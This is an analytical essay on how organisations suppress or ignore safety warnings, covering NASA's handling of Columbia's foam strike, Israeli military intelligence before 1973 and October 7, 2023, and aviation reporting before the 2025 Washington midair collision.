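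In October 2002 a piece of bipod foam about a foot long hit one of Atlantis's boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier loss it had noticed from the bipod. Managers gave it a lower classification, and the deadline for explaining it slipped until after Columbia's flight. The managers were under pressure to keep to the schedule. The next shuttle had to collect a space station crew before they passed a 180-day limit in orbit, and headquarters wanted a major part of the station launched by February 2004.

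At the review before that next flight, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not lose foam. The calculation left out three known losses, included a second ramp where nobody had ever seen a loss, and ignored the losses that cameras had probably missed. The board calculated a loss on about one flight in ten. Nobody had noticed two of the losses it counted until it asked NASA to go back through the film. The feedback was one-sided, since NASA's estimate of the danger was low partly because nobody had checked for missed losses.

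### How managers stopped the requests

The day after launch, the photo analysts found that debris had struck Columbia. The debris was larger than any they had seen before, and no camera showed clearly where it had hit. The group's chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a senior shuttle manager, to get pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale agreed to look into it, but did not call the military until five days later.

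Boeing engineers worked on the problem over the holiday weekend, even though managers had decided it could wait. They used a program called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will cut into a tile. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this result because Crater usually overestimated damage and did not account for the tile's stronger lower layer. But the tests behind Crater had used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times as large. The engineer running the program had used it only twice before.

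The engineers studying the strike, known as the Debris Assessment Team, agreed that they needed pictures. On January 21 two more requests went out:

- Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, phoned Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle systems integration, because White's employees on the team were worried. Austin asked the Defense Department what a request would involve.
- Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, emailed managers in his own engineering department: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He went that way largely because the managers running the flight had taken so little part in the team's work. They later saw his request as something engineers would like to have, not something the flight needed.

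On the morning of January 22, Hale finally asked the military to start planning, and it began looking for suitable equipment. Austin told Linda Ham about this. She chaired the Mission Management Team, which was in charge of the flight. Ham called several managers to ask whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said they knew of no official request. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said publicly that she had not known the Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures, but she had never asked the team.

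Ham was worried that turning the shuttle to show its wing would interrupt the crew's experiments. According to notes the board obtained, she also said nothing could be done about any damage. Managers said past pictures had not been very good, but nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could now photograph.

Managers could still have asked for pictures. On January 23 flight director LeRoy Cain passed on word that the shuttle program did not want outside pictures, and called the matter "a dead issue". On January 29 a senior official at headquarters accepted a military offer of help, but only at low priority, because the Mission Management Team had already decided the foam was not a safety problem. The military never took the pictures.

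### What the engineers took from the refusal

The Debris Assessment Team thought managers had turned down its request, but Ham had partly been responding to Hale's call, which stemmed from Page's request. A contractor manager had told Pam Madera, the team's other co-chair, that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what this meant, most of them shrugged. They had decided at the time that they could not show such a need.

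The engineers needed pictures to find out whether the damage was dangerous, but managers wanted proof of danger before requesting them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had reversed the burden of proof. In high-risk work, it wrote, "operations must be proved safe, rather than the other way around".

Rocha wrote an email that described the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the pictures through her department. Rocha declined because he thought managers would not change their minds without firm data. The team also dropped a slide about the pictures from its briefing. Team members later told the board that people who raised doubts about safety risked ridicule.

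Bob Daugherty, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, simulated landings with two flat tires, in case heat had damaged the landing gear. He sent his favorable results to a wide group but shared the worst ones only with his managers and a few engineers. People in Rosen and Tesser's experiment also passed on good news more readily than bad.

On January 24, so many engineers came to hear the team's findings that some had to stand in the hallway. In the 40-minute briefing, the team stressed how uncertain its analysis was but concluded that the analysis did not show a danger to the flight. The Mission Management Team then heard a summary that lasted about three minutes. Ham asked whether the damage was only a turnaround issue, and the manager giving the summary agreed. The official minutes of the meeting did not mention the foam.

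Ham and the other managers had some reason to feel reassured. The team's analysis found no danger, and on January 26 Rocha wrote that he accepted it. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom managers trusted, had told them from early on that any damage would be minor. (He was not an expert on the carbon panels at the front of the wing, where the foam had made the fatal hole.) But taking a picture would have used little more than some experiment time, while missing serious damage could lead to seven deaths, so under the decision rule described earlier even a weak signal would have justified requesting one.

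The board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress in 2003 that nobody knew whether pictures would have saved the crew, Furniss reported in FlightGlobal. NASA later worked out a possible rescue in which Columbia's crew could have lasted until February 15 by saving their supplies, and Atlantis could have been ready to fetch them by February 10 if nothing went wrong. But managers would have had to know about the damage for certain before January 22, the day they canceled the request. The rescue plan also assumed that the pictures would be unclear and that astronauts would find the hole on a spacewalk. The best chance of a rescue may therefore have passed before Ham stepped in, so the five days Hale took to call the military seem to have done at least as much harm as the cancellation.

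### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described a similar process, which she called the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its boosters. Hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights. The process Vaughan described can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking lives. Engineers find that a part is behaving in a way its design does not allow, study the problem, decide that the shuttle can tolerate it, and fly again. When the flight goes well, they come to see the fault as normal, and they compare the next, slightly worse fault with the last one instead of with the original design.

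The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same process in the history of foam strikes. It also disagreed with the physicist Richard Feynman, who had compared launching shuttles with known faults to Russian roulette. In the board's view, the launches look that way only in hindsight, because the people approving each one did not think they were risking a disaster.

The two accidents may not match closely. The board noted that booster engineers had written increasingly worried documents before Challenger, and it found no similar documents about foam. NASA had also expected some tile damage and budgeted for repairs before the first launch. Ham's emails weaken the comparison too. She had attended the meeting that accepted the argument for flying after the October foam strike, but on January 21 she told her boss that the argument "was lousy then and still is". Schedule pressure may explain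 the decision to fly at least as well as normalization does.

Vaughan helped persuade the board to look beyond technical causes, according to a NASA history volume (2006), so Columbia is not an independent test of her theory either.

### The remedy and who controls it

Safety staff attended the important meetings during Columbia's flight but said little. When a colleague mentioned the possibility of getting images to NASA's top safety official, the official left the decision to the shuttle managers. The board thought funding was part of the problem, because the shuttle program largely paid for the people who were supposed to check it. The commission that investigated Challenger had called for an independent safety office. NASA created one at headquarters in 1986, but safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programs for funding. Government auditors criticized this arrangement in 1990,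 and it had not changed by 2003.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs. Only this authority could waive technical requirements. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. In October 2002, such an authority could have stopped managers from downgrading the foam strike.

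NASA now divides this work among its chief engineer, its safety office and its health and medical office. NASA's budget document *Safety, Security, and Mission Services* gives these offices their own funding, under the name Agency Technical Authority. According to NASA's *Office of the Chief Engineer*, the chief engineer's office is the main adviser to NASA's head, the Administrator, on whether programs are technically ready.

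In 2003 NASA also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists run their own tests and analyses. SpaceRef's *NASA Announces Independent Engineering and Safety Center* said it would draw on about 250 people and report to the director of NASA's Langley center. It is now part of the chief engineer's office, which funds it. One of its purposes is to bring alternative technical opinions to senior management, according to *Purpose, Principles, and Challenges of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center*. The center's review board votes on major decisions and records any disagreement.

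The center's power to stop work is less clear. Its director, Ralph Roe, said in Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004) that the center could halt a flight or the use of a piece of hardware. (During Columbia's flight, Roe had been one of the managers who said pictures were not needed.) NASA has since described the center's work as making assessments and recommendations, which sounds more like advice than a veto.

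By September 2016 the center had accepted 715 requests, 46% of them from engineering and scientific groups and 18% from program managers, according to NASA (2016). Only 1%, or about seven, were anonymous, so the center seems to play a very different role from NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots. These figures do not show how often the center changed a decision.

### Starliner

On the first shuttle flight after Columbia, in 2005, another large piece of foam came off the tank, and NASA paused launches again, BTW Media recounts. A better test of whether managers had learned to listen came in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station on a test flight. Several thrusters failed on the way, but the capsule regained control before docking. NASA and Boeing spent the summer testing thrusters. In September NASA sent the capsule home without its crew,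 and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, Aerospace America reported.

In February 2026 NASA published an investigation report that placed the flight in the agency's most serious category of mishap, because it could have ended much worse (NASA 2026). The investigators found that, during the mission, leaders at Boeing and in NASA's Commercial Crew Program kept signaling that they accepted the risk and were ready for the capsule to leave the station. Many people saw this as "premature and dismissive", the investigators wrote in a passage quoted by Roberto (2026), who had researched Columbia. The signals divided the team and damaged trust. People outside Boeing and the program felt especially excluded, and some said that the astronauts' safety was less central than it might have been, according to Scientific American.

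SpaceQ reported that the investigators also blamed schedule pressure and a program culture that "prioritized provider success over technical rigor". The provider was Boeing. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in decision making and leadership, not hardware. He said leaders had failed to notice the breakdown in trust and step in.

More than twenty years after Columbia, leaders were still making it clear which answer they wanted, but this time NASA kept gathering evidence and chose the cautious option. The independent offices may have helped, but the circumstances were also much easier. The thruster failures were obvious, so nobody had to prove there was a problem before investigating it. The crew could wait on the station for months, and they had another way home.

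## Israeli military intelligence in 1973 and 2023

After failing to foresee the war of 1973, the Israeli army's intelligence directorate, known as Aman, set up an office whose job was to disagree. In September 2023 the head of this office warned that Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation, but the warning apparently had no effect. Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, killing more than 1,200 people and kidnapping 251, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025).

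### The assumption of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, October 6, 1973. Aman had assumed that Egypt would not try to recapture the Sinai Peninsula until it had enough air power to support a large ground offensive, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis call this assumption the *conceptzia*, or concept. Egypt did not yet have the air power, so Aman expected no attack for several years.

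Aman was wrong about what Egypt wanted. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) explains that President Anwar Sadat wanted to trap Israel in a war it could not sustain and force it to negotiate the return of Sinai. He did not need to defeat Israel's army, so Egypt could attempt this with a weak air force. Aman's analysts nevertheless made each new sign of war fit the assumption. For example, they could explain troops gathering near the Suez Canal as an exercise, which is how Egypt disguised its build-up.

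A false alarm that spring had made the assumption seem more credible. The army's chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered costly preparations for war, while Aman's chief, Eliyahu Zeira, thought an attack unlikely. No attack came, which gave Israel's leaders more reason to trust Zeira when Egypt massed troops again in the fall.

After the war, a commission led by Chief Justice Shimon Agranat concluded that Aman had received ample warning and discounted it until the morning of the attack. The commission also objected to Aman's control of the national estimate, the threat assessment ministers relied on. No other agency produced one, so ministers had nothing to compare it with. But they may not have wanted a second opinion. Bruce Riedel, a former US intelligence analyst quoted by Hanauer and Connell, points out that the political leadership also deeply believed in the concept.

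### Rival analysts and a devil's advocate

*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes the reforms. The army had its regional commands produce analyses that competed with Aman's. The Mossad (the foreign intelligence service), the Shin Bet (the domestic security service) and the Foreign Ministry set up their own research departments. The commission also wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser, but the agencies indicated that they would isolate anyone who took the job, and prime ministers did not want a go-between. Aman remained the only body able to produce a complete national estimate.

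Aman's devil's advocate office criticized the work of Aman's analysts and wrote papers arguing the opposite case. It also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the rest of the defense establishment considered unlikely. Its memos went directly to Aman's director and all major decision makers, so the analysts it criticized could not block them. Kuperwasser says the office employed very experienced officers whom the analysts respected.

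Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusions. Kuperwasser says that analysts seldom wrote these memos, even though senior officers did not criticize those who did. He suggests that the official estimates already included their views. But analysts would also have written few memos if they expected them to hurt their careers. Kuperwasser had run Aman's research division for five years, so he knew the system well but was not a neutral judge of it.

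After the same war, CIA head William Colby proposed a similar office for the United States, but the effort never led to a decision to create it (Marchio 2023, *Analytical Tradecraft*).

### The plan that Aman captured

By 2023 Israel had a new concept. Army inquiries published in February 2025 found that intelligence officers had thought Hamas was deterred after a short war in May 2021. The officers saw its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, as a pragmatist who did not want a major escalation, according to FDD (2025). Israel's government had supported payments to Gaza through Qatar, partly because it hoped that governing would moderate Hamas. As in 1973, a warning that contradicted the intelligence estimate also contradicted the government's policy.

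The army released only part of its findings, so many details of what happened before the attack come from press reports, including most of the details that Hanauer and Connell collected.

Aman obtained a Hamas plan for a mass attack, which Aman called "Jericho Wall", in 2022. According to press reports, the plan was 40 pages long and described drones disabling cameras and communications before fighters attacked army bases and border communities. Hamas attacked in almost exactly this way on October 7, 2023.

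Warnings about the plan seem to have become weaker as they moved through the army. In July 2022 the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, reportedly called such an invasion the gravest threat Israel's forces faced there. In November the army's Southern Command gave the plan one page in a document of about 60 and called it a "raid", according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. When Herzi Halevi first visited the command as chief of staff in January 2023, nobody mentioned the plan. He has said he learned of it only after the war began.

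Ynet also reports that Aman had found an earlier, less detailed version of the plan in 2018. Some senior officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the attack did not know this, so they could not see that Hamas had been developing it for years. If they had known, they might have asked for more troops on the border.

In Southern Command's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack, several dozen attackers crossed at six to eight points. On October 7, about 5,500 came through 114 breaches in the fence, according to the army's count in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*.

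### What Aman stopped collecting

Leaders' priorities had also changed what Aman could detect. It focused on Iran and on Hezbollah, the armed group in Lebanon. Within Gaza, it mostly watched rockets, which Hamas had fired by the thousand in 2021. According to Israeli press reports, only three people in the Gaza Division still studied Hamas's ground forces. Unit 8200, Aman's signals intelligence unit, had cut the number of staff working on Gaza and stopped collecting intelligence there at night and on weekends. Aman had also closed its unit for monitoring Arabic-language media. The New York Times reported that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies because it considered it a waste of effort. Soldiers later found walkie-talkies of this kind on dead attackers.

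This is another case of one-sided feedback. Aman collected less because it thought Hamas was not a serious threat, so it had less evidence that could have changed its mind. A human source in Gaza reportedly told the Shin Bet to expect an attack in the week after Yom Kippur. Managers did not pass the report up because they assumed more intelligence would arrive if the attack were really near, but that assumption was less reasonable after Israel had cut so much of its collection.

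### The analyst and her superiors

In July 2023 a noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200 reported that elite Hamas battalions were training twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli border communities. "This is a plan designed to start a war," she wrote. According to press reports, she was told that her scenario was "completely imaginary" and that analysts had to separate what Hamas did for show from what was realistic. That was the right distinction to draw, but drawing it would have required collecting more intelligence.

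The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* attributes the dismissal to Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the division's intelligence officer at the time of the attack. When the analyst contacted the division again in late September, he told her that a raid was unlikely and put off discussing it until after the Sukkot holiday, but Hamas attacked as the holidays were ending.

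Amidror disputes much of this in a petition, made public in October 2026, against his dismissal from the army. Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026) reports his claim that he ordered the search that led the analyst to the exercise. He quotes an email telling her that he wanted "not to bring the assessment down but to raise it". He also says he started a discussion to challenge the prevailing view, but he did not invite her, and he acknowledges that it was scheduled for after the holidays. He argues that warning of war was not the job of a division's intelligence officer, while the army says warning was part of his role. The court rejected his claims.

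Border sentries, mostly young women doing military service, also reported that Hamas fighters were rehearsing attacks and studying the fence. Superiors told them that the people they saw were farmers, and one commander reportedly threatened to court-martial a sentry if she went on talking about "nonsense". Such a threat could silence a whole unit, but the sentries and the analyst kept reporting, unlike the NASA engineers who dropped their requests during Columbia's last flight. The bigger problem in this case was how superiors responded to the reports.

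The rival research units did not help much either. The Mossad and the Shin Bet produced little analysis of threats from Gaza. When mid-ranking analysts told senior officers in early September that Hamas was willing to escalate, Southern Command's top intelligence officer reportedly answered, "It's not going to happen." Separate units protect against error only if they make different mistakes. If five units each have a 30% chance of missing an attack, all five will miss it about once in 400 cases when their errors are independent, but 30% of the time when they share the assumption that causes the error.

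### What the devil's advocate wrote

By 2023 the devil's advocate office consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to Israeli television. Its head later told Channel 12 that he had tried to challenge the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He sent his argument to senior policy and military officials on September 21 and 26, spoke at an Aman meeting on the 26th, and presented it to Aman's director the next day. The office evidently still had the access to senior officials that Kuperwasser described.

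The office's argument seems to have been fairly general. By its head's account, it was that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Hamas saw deep changes in the strategic situation. The analyst had more detailed evidence, of battalions rehearsing the capture of a village, but no way to get it to top leaders. A stronger system might have combined this evidence with the office's access to those leaders.

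Other officers were questioning the concept. In September the army set up "red teams", groups assigned to challenge its assumptions about Hamas. Ynet reports that at the end of the month the teams largely agreed with the prevailing view that Sinwar did not want escalation. Amit Saar, the head of Aman's research division, has said he drafted an urgent letter warning the prime minister that Israel's enemies saw a good opportunity to attack. He planned to send it after the holidays.

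### What the inquiries found

The army's inquiries of February 2025 blamed underestimation of Hamas, missed warning signs and too much reliance on surveillance technology, among other things. Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that some findings repeated those of the Agranat Commission. The inquiries also found that the army lacked critical internal review of its estimates, which the devil's advocate office was meant to provide.

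In November 2025 a panel of former senior officers under retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. The panel concluded in its official summary that Israel had not lacked information and that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", as quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. It also faulted Aman for failing to keep up its research on Hamas, Israel National News reported. Defense Minister Israel Katz then ordered another body to re-evaluate the findings, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel on Hamas attack*.

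Another retired general, Roni Numa, has been investigating how the army handled Jericho Wall. Ynet reports that, according to testimony to his panel, only two or three junior noncommissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. Most senior officers had seen it as a guide to building up forces. Numa was still investigating in July 2026, and his mandate does not cover politicians. Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the attack.

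### Signals, noise and hindsight

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied an earlier surprise attack in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She argued that American officials had plenty of signals of a Japanese attack, but that these were mixed with a mass of irrelevant or misleading information, which she called noise. It becomes clear which reports mattered only after an attack, because each has several plausible explanations beforehand.

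On the night before October 7, Israeli intelligence noticed that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards, which would help them communicate inside Israel. Hamas had done this during earlier exercises, and no attack had followed. Halevi and other commanders discussed the activity before dawn, decided that it was probably another exercise, and left the border forces as they were. But about three hours before the attack, Halevi reportedly asked Aman to look at its information again without assuming that Hamas wanted to avoid war. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request of its kind from a senior leader.

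Hindsight also affects how people judge the officers who made these decisions. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999) has a chapter on this problem. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate how likely various results were. Afterwards, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Investigators who know the outcome, as the Turgeman panel did, can make a similar mistake about what others should have foreseen.

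One way to reduce this bias is to look at what people wrote before the attack. The analyst's July email is evidence that somebody could read the signs correctly without knowing the outcome. This test is imperfect because reporters and investigators went looking for the people who had been right. A fair assessment would also count the false alarms from those years. Wohlstetter's argument seems stronger for the SIM cards, which were ambiguous on their own, than for the summer as a whole, when the captured plan, the drills and the sentries' reports came from different sources and suggested the same thing.

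### Was the failure inevitable?

In a 1978 article on why intelligence failures are inevitable, Richard Betts put most of the blame on leaders. He argued that analysts often find the relevant facts, and that leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He also doubted the usual remedies. Leaders have little time to weigh competing analyses. Acting on constant worst-case warnings is expensive, and the warnings soon lose their effect. A permanent devil's advocate can become a ritual, because everyone knows that the office's job is to disagree.

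This matters for the decision rule described earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a devil's advocate objects in 90% of cases where a danger is real and in 80% of cases where it is not. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so an objection raises a 1% probability of danger to only about 1.1%. If an ordinary analyst raises the alarm in 30% of the real cases and 1% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 30, and an alarm raises the same 1% to about 23%. A leader could learn more by studying the devil's advocate's arguments, but Betts thought leaders did not have the time.

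Parts of the 2023 case support Betts. The devil's advocate reached Aman's director but did not persuade him. The red teams may have done harm, since leaders could believe that somebody had tested the concept. Even Hanauer and Connell, who want more formal methods for challenging assumptions, doubt that a larger devil's advocate office would have convinced the army's leaders.

In Betts's account, leaders hear the warning and reject it, but Halevi apparently never heard of the captured plan. That was a failure to pass a warning up the chain, which better rules could plausibly fix. An office with one civilian is also a poor test of what a well-staffed one could do. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* argues that even with this office, Israel had no effective way of questioning its assumptions. Michael (2024), in *Intelligence Supervision*,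 reviews a book about the office and calls such work difficult but indispensable. Resistance to reform is another explanation. According to Roll, in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, Israel has reviewed its intelligence system repeatedly but adopted only some of the recommendations, because its institutions resisted and senior politicians lacked the resolve to overrule them.

The office also lacked authority. According to the published accounts, it could write to anyone but could not order more collection, demand an answer or put troops on alert. Because it was short of both staff and authority, one failure cannot show which shortage mattered more, or whether Betts is right that neither more staff nor more authority would have been enough.

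Giving such an office the power to mobilize the army would lead to expensive false alarms like the one in the spring of 1973. Letting it order further investigation would cost much less. The office could have had Unit 8200 listen to Gaza at night for a month, or required Aman to test the captured plan in a war game with the analyst present. Even a late discovery might have helped. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond on October 7, said that one hour's warning would have let him close the roads and get his soldiers into position.

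More listening in Gaza would probably have meant less elsewhere. Roll notes that the same institutions achieved remarkable operational successes after late 2023, some against Hezbollah and Iran, which Aman had been watching instead of Hamas.

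## Confidential reporting in aviation and the Washington collision of 2025

Israel's devil's advocate office could write to anyone, but nobody had to act on what it wrote. American aviation has a much larger channel with the same weakness. Since 1976 the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has taken confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. It protects the people who send them, but it cannot make anyone fix a problem. Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls near Washington's Reagan National Airport for years before an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided there on January 29, 2025, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft.

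### Why NASA runs the system

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later TWA flight 514 hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, started a reporting program in May 1975. But pilots had good reason not to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognized that its enforcement role would deter people from reporting, so it asked NASA to act as a third party. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened under NASA's management in April 1976. The FAA still funds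 it and grants the protection from penalties.

### How NASA handles a report

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes all identifying details, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original. Only the reports that analysts select for closer study enter the public database. Without the name, NASA can't write back to the reporter, but it publishes lessons from reports in a monthly newsletter.

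A pilot who broke a rule and reported it can avoid a fine or a license suspension, although the FAA may still make a finding that a violation occurred. The waiver has four conditions:

- the violation was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days

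The waiver does not cover air traffic controllers, who have a separate program, NASA explains.

The ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, about 408 per working day. When analysts see a hazard, they alert an organization that can address it, using a bulletin if the matter is urgent and a "For Your Information" notice if it is not. They discuss some alerts with the FAA in a monthly call. NASA's figures imply one alert for about every 190 reports before 2014 and one for about every 600 in the next ten years. Analysts may have raised their threshold for sending alerts as the number of reports grew, or more of the newer reports may be duplicates or describe minor problems.

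One notice in 2023 concerned taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but acknowledged that the markings could be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to repaint and enlarge an X on the pavement, and to move it closer to the runway edge so that nobody would mistake the area for one in use. Because the area met the standards, an inspector checking only for compliance might have found nothing to report.

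The reports are much less useful for measuring how common a danger is. People report only what they notice and choose to write down, so a rise in reports may mean more danger or just more willingness to report. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an online reference article, cautions against treating the database as a statistically valid sample. Pilots also hold back reports because reporting takes effort, they fear the consequences, or they doubt that anything will change. Confidentiality does not fix the last problem, which is another instance of the feedback loop.

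### What the records showed before the collision

The main source for the events below is *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents.

Helicopter Route 4 followed the east bank of the Potomac, under the path of jets landing on the airport's runway 33. A helicopter flying directly over the riverbank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach. Controllers relied heavily on helicopter pilots to see the jets and stay clear. On the night of the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the jet in sight, but he was probably looking at another plane. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew thought they were below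 the 200-foot limit.

After the collision, analysts reviewed radar data from October 2021 to December 2024. They found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial airplane near the airport were less than one nautical mile (about 6,076 feet) apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The table compares these counts with the number of close calls between helicopters and airplanes that people reported.

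| Source | Period | Events | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports through airlines | 2020–2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Radar, closest encounters | 2021–2024 | 85 | 26 |
| Radar, all encounters | 2021–2024 | 15,214 | about 4,700 |

The 15,214 encounters involved 1.6% of commercial flights at the airport. Most were probably legal and uneventful, although the radar data do not show whether the pilots could see each other and were keeping a safe distance. The 85 closest encounters are more worrying. Pilots reported close calls at a rate roughly similar to that of these 85, so they may have been reporting many of the worst encounters, but nobody has matched the reports to the encounters.

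Some of the reports described almost exactly what later happened. One pilot landing on runway 33 wrote that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the airplane, then seemed to turn straight into its path. In April 2024, another pilot asked for better separation from helicopters along the river after passing about 300 feet above one that the controllers never mentioned.

### What the controllers asked for

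In 2013, after a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area, controllers at the airport formed a helicopter working group. Members told the NTSB that they proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway and away from the approach to runway 33. They raised the idea again in later years. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or "continuity of government operations", and another knew of no formal reply.

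The NTSB found no records of these requests or of any replies, so the evidence for them is what people remembered after the collision. A later proposal, from 2022, is better documented. The group asked the FAA to mark three collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. It had chosen them from encounters flagged by the FAA's own risk software. The FAA's chart office refused because hotspots were for traffic on the ground and did not fit the chart's specifications. But it accepted the group's changes to helicopter zones, which were meant to reduce noise.

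Marking the hotspots would have taken almost no effort, so even weak evidence would have justified it under the decision rule described earlier. It might also have corrected a dangerous misunderstanding, since most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed believed that staying at or below 200 feet kept them clear of the jets. Moving the route would have been harder because police, medical and military helicopters needed another way through. Still, the FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision and removed that part of Route 4 from its charts within about six weeks.

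### Why the FAA did not act

The NTSB did not find a single decision to ignore the danger. The FAA's national comparisons are part of the explanation, because they made Reagan look ordinary. Cockpit collision-avoidance systems there issued instructions to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But these systems do not issue them below about 900 feet, and many of the jets met helicopters lower than that. The FAA's national analyses also combined all traffic at an airport, which hid the problem with helicopters.

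Reviewers then filtered out much of what the risk software flagged. The software produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the FAA classified none of them as near midair collisions. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and helicopters could come very close to jets without breaking one. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for studying such encounters as a group and telling control towers where the risks were. It stopped the process after three months to revise it, and still had not restored it nationwide when the NTSB finished its report.

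Managers also had to keep to a schedule. The tower's operations manager testified that controllers would "just make it work" as traffic grew. A contractor who audited the tower had raised concerns about the helicopter routes with the tower's manager, but the FAA did not treat the audits as signs of a wider problem.

Accounts of how safe it was to speak up differ. A former quality-control specialist at the tower told investigators that managers discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad", and that she faced retaliation after raising concerns. But controllers said they felt comfortable using their confidential program. Both accounts could be true, because protection for written reports may not extend to someone who keeps pressing a manager in person.

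False alarms were a problem in the tower as well. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony to Congress by the NTSB's chair, cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of controllers' conflict alerts are a nuisance. (DCA is the airport's code.) In the half hour before the collision, the alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. Hearing it so often could have taught him to ignore it, but he responded to the last alert within about six seconds, and part of that delay was because he was finishing another call. He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, but did not warn either crew that they were about to collide.

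### Collecting a warning and having to answer it

The reporting programs protected the people who used them and stored their reports, and radar recorded thousands of encounters. But nobody was required to combine this evidence for a single airport or to give the controllers a reasoned answer. The working group had already analyzed the data, identified the right location and proposed a remedy. By then, requiring an official to respond would probably have helped more than collecting more reports.

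A duty to review does little if nobody checks that the reviews happen. FAA rules required an annual review of helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any such review for the Washington chart. A duty to reply can also be too narrow. The chart office gave a reason for rejecting the hotspots, but it concerned the definition of a hotspot and did not address the danger of a collision. A more useful rule would require whoever rejects a safety proposal to explain how they will otherwise reduce the risk, or why they accept it.

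Warnings also often failed to reach the people who might have changed their behavior. Many helicopters had no collision-avoidance system, so their crews could set off an alarm in a jet without knowing it, and the FAA had no process for telling them. When one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had been setting off these alarms, it changed its procedures. Army pilots felt free to raise concerns, but the Army's near-miss system contained no reports from around the airport.

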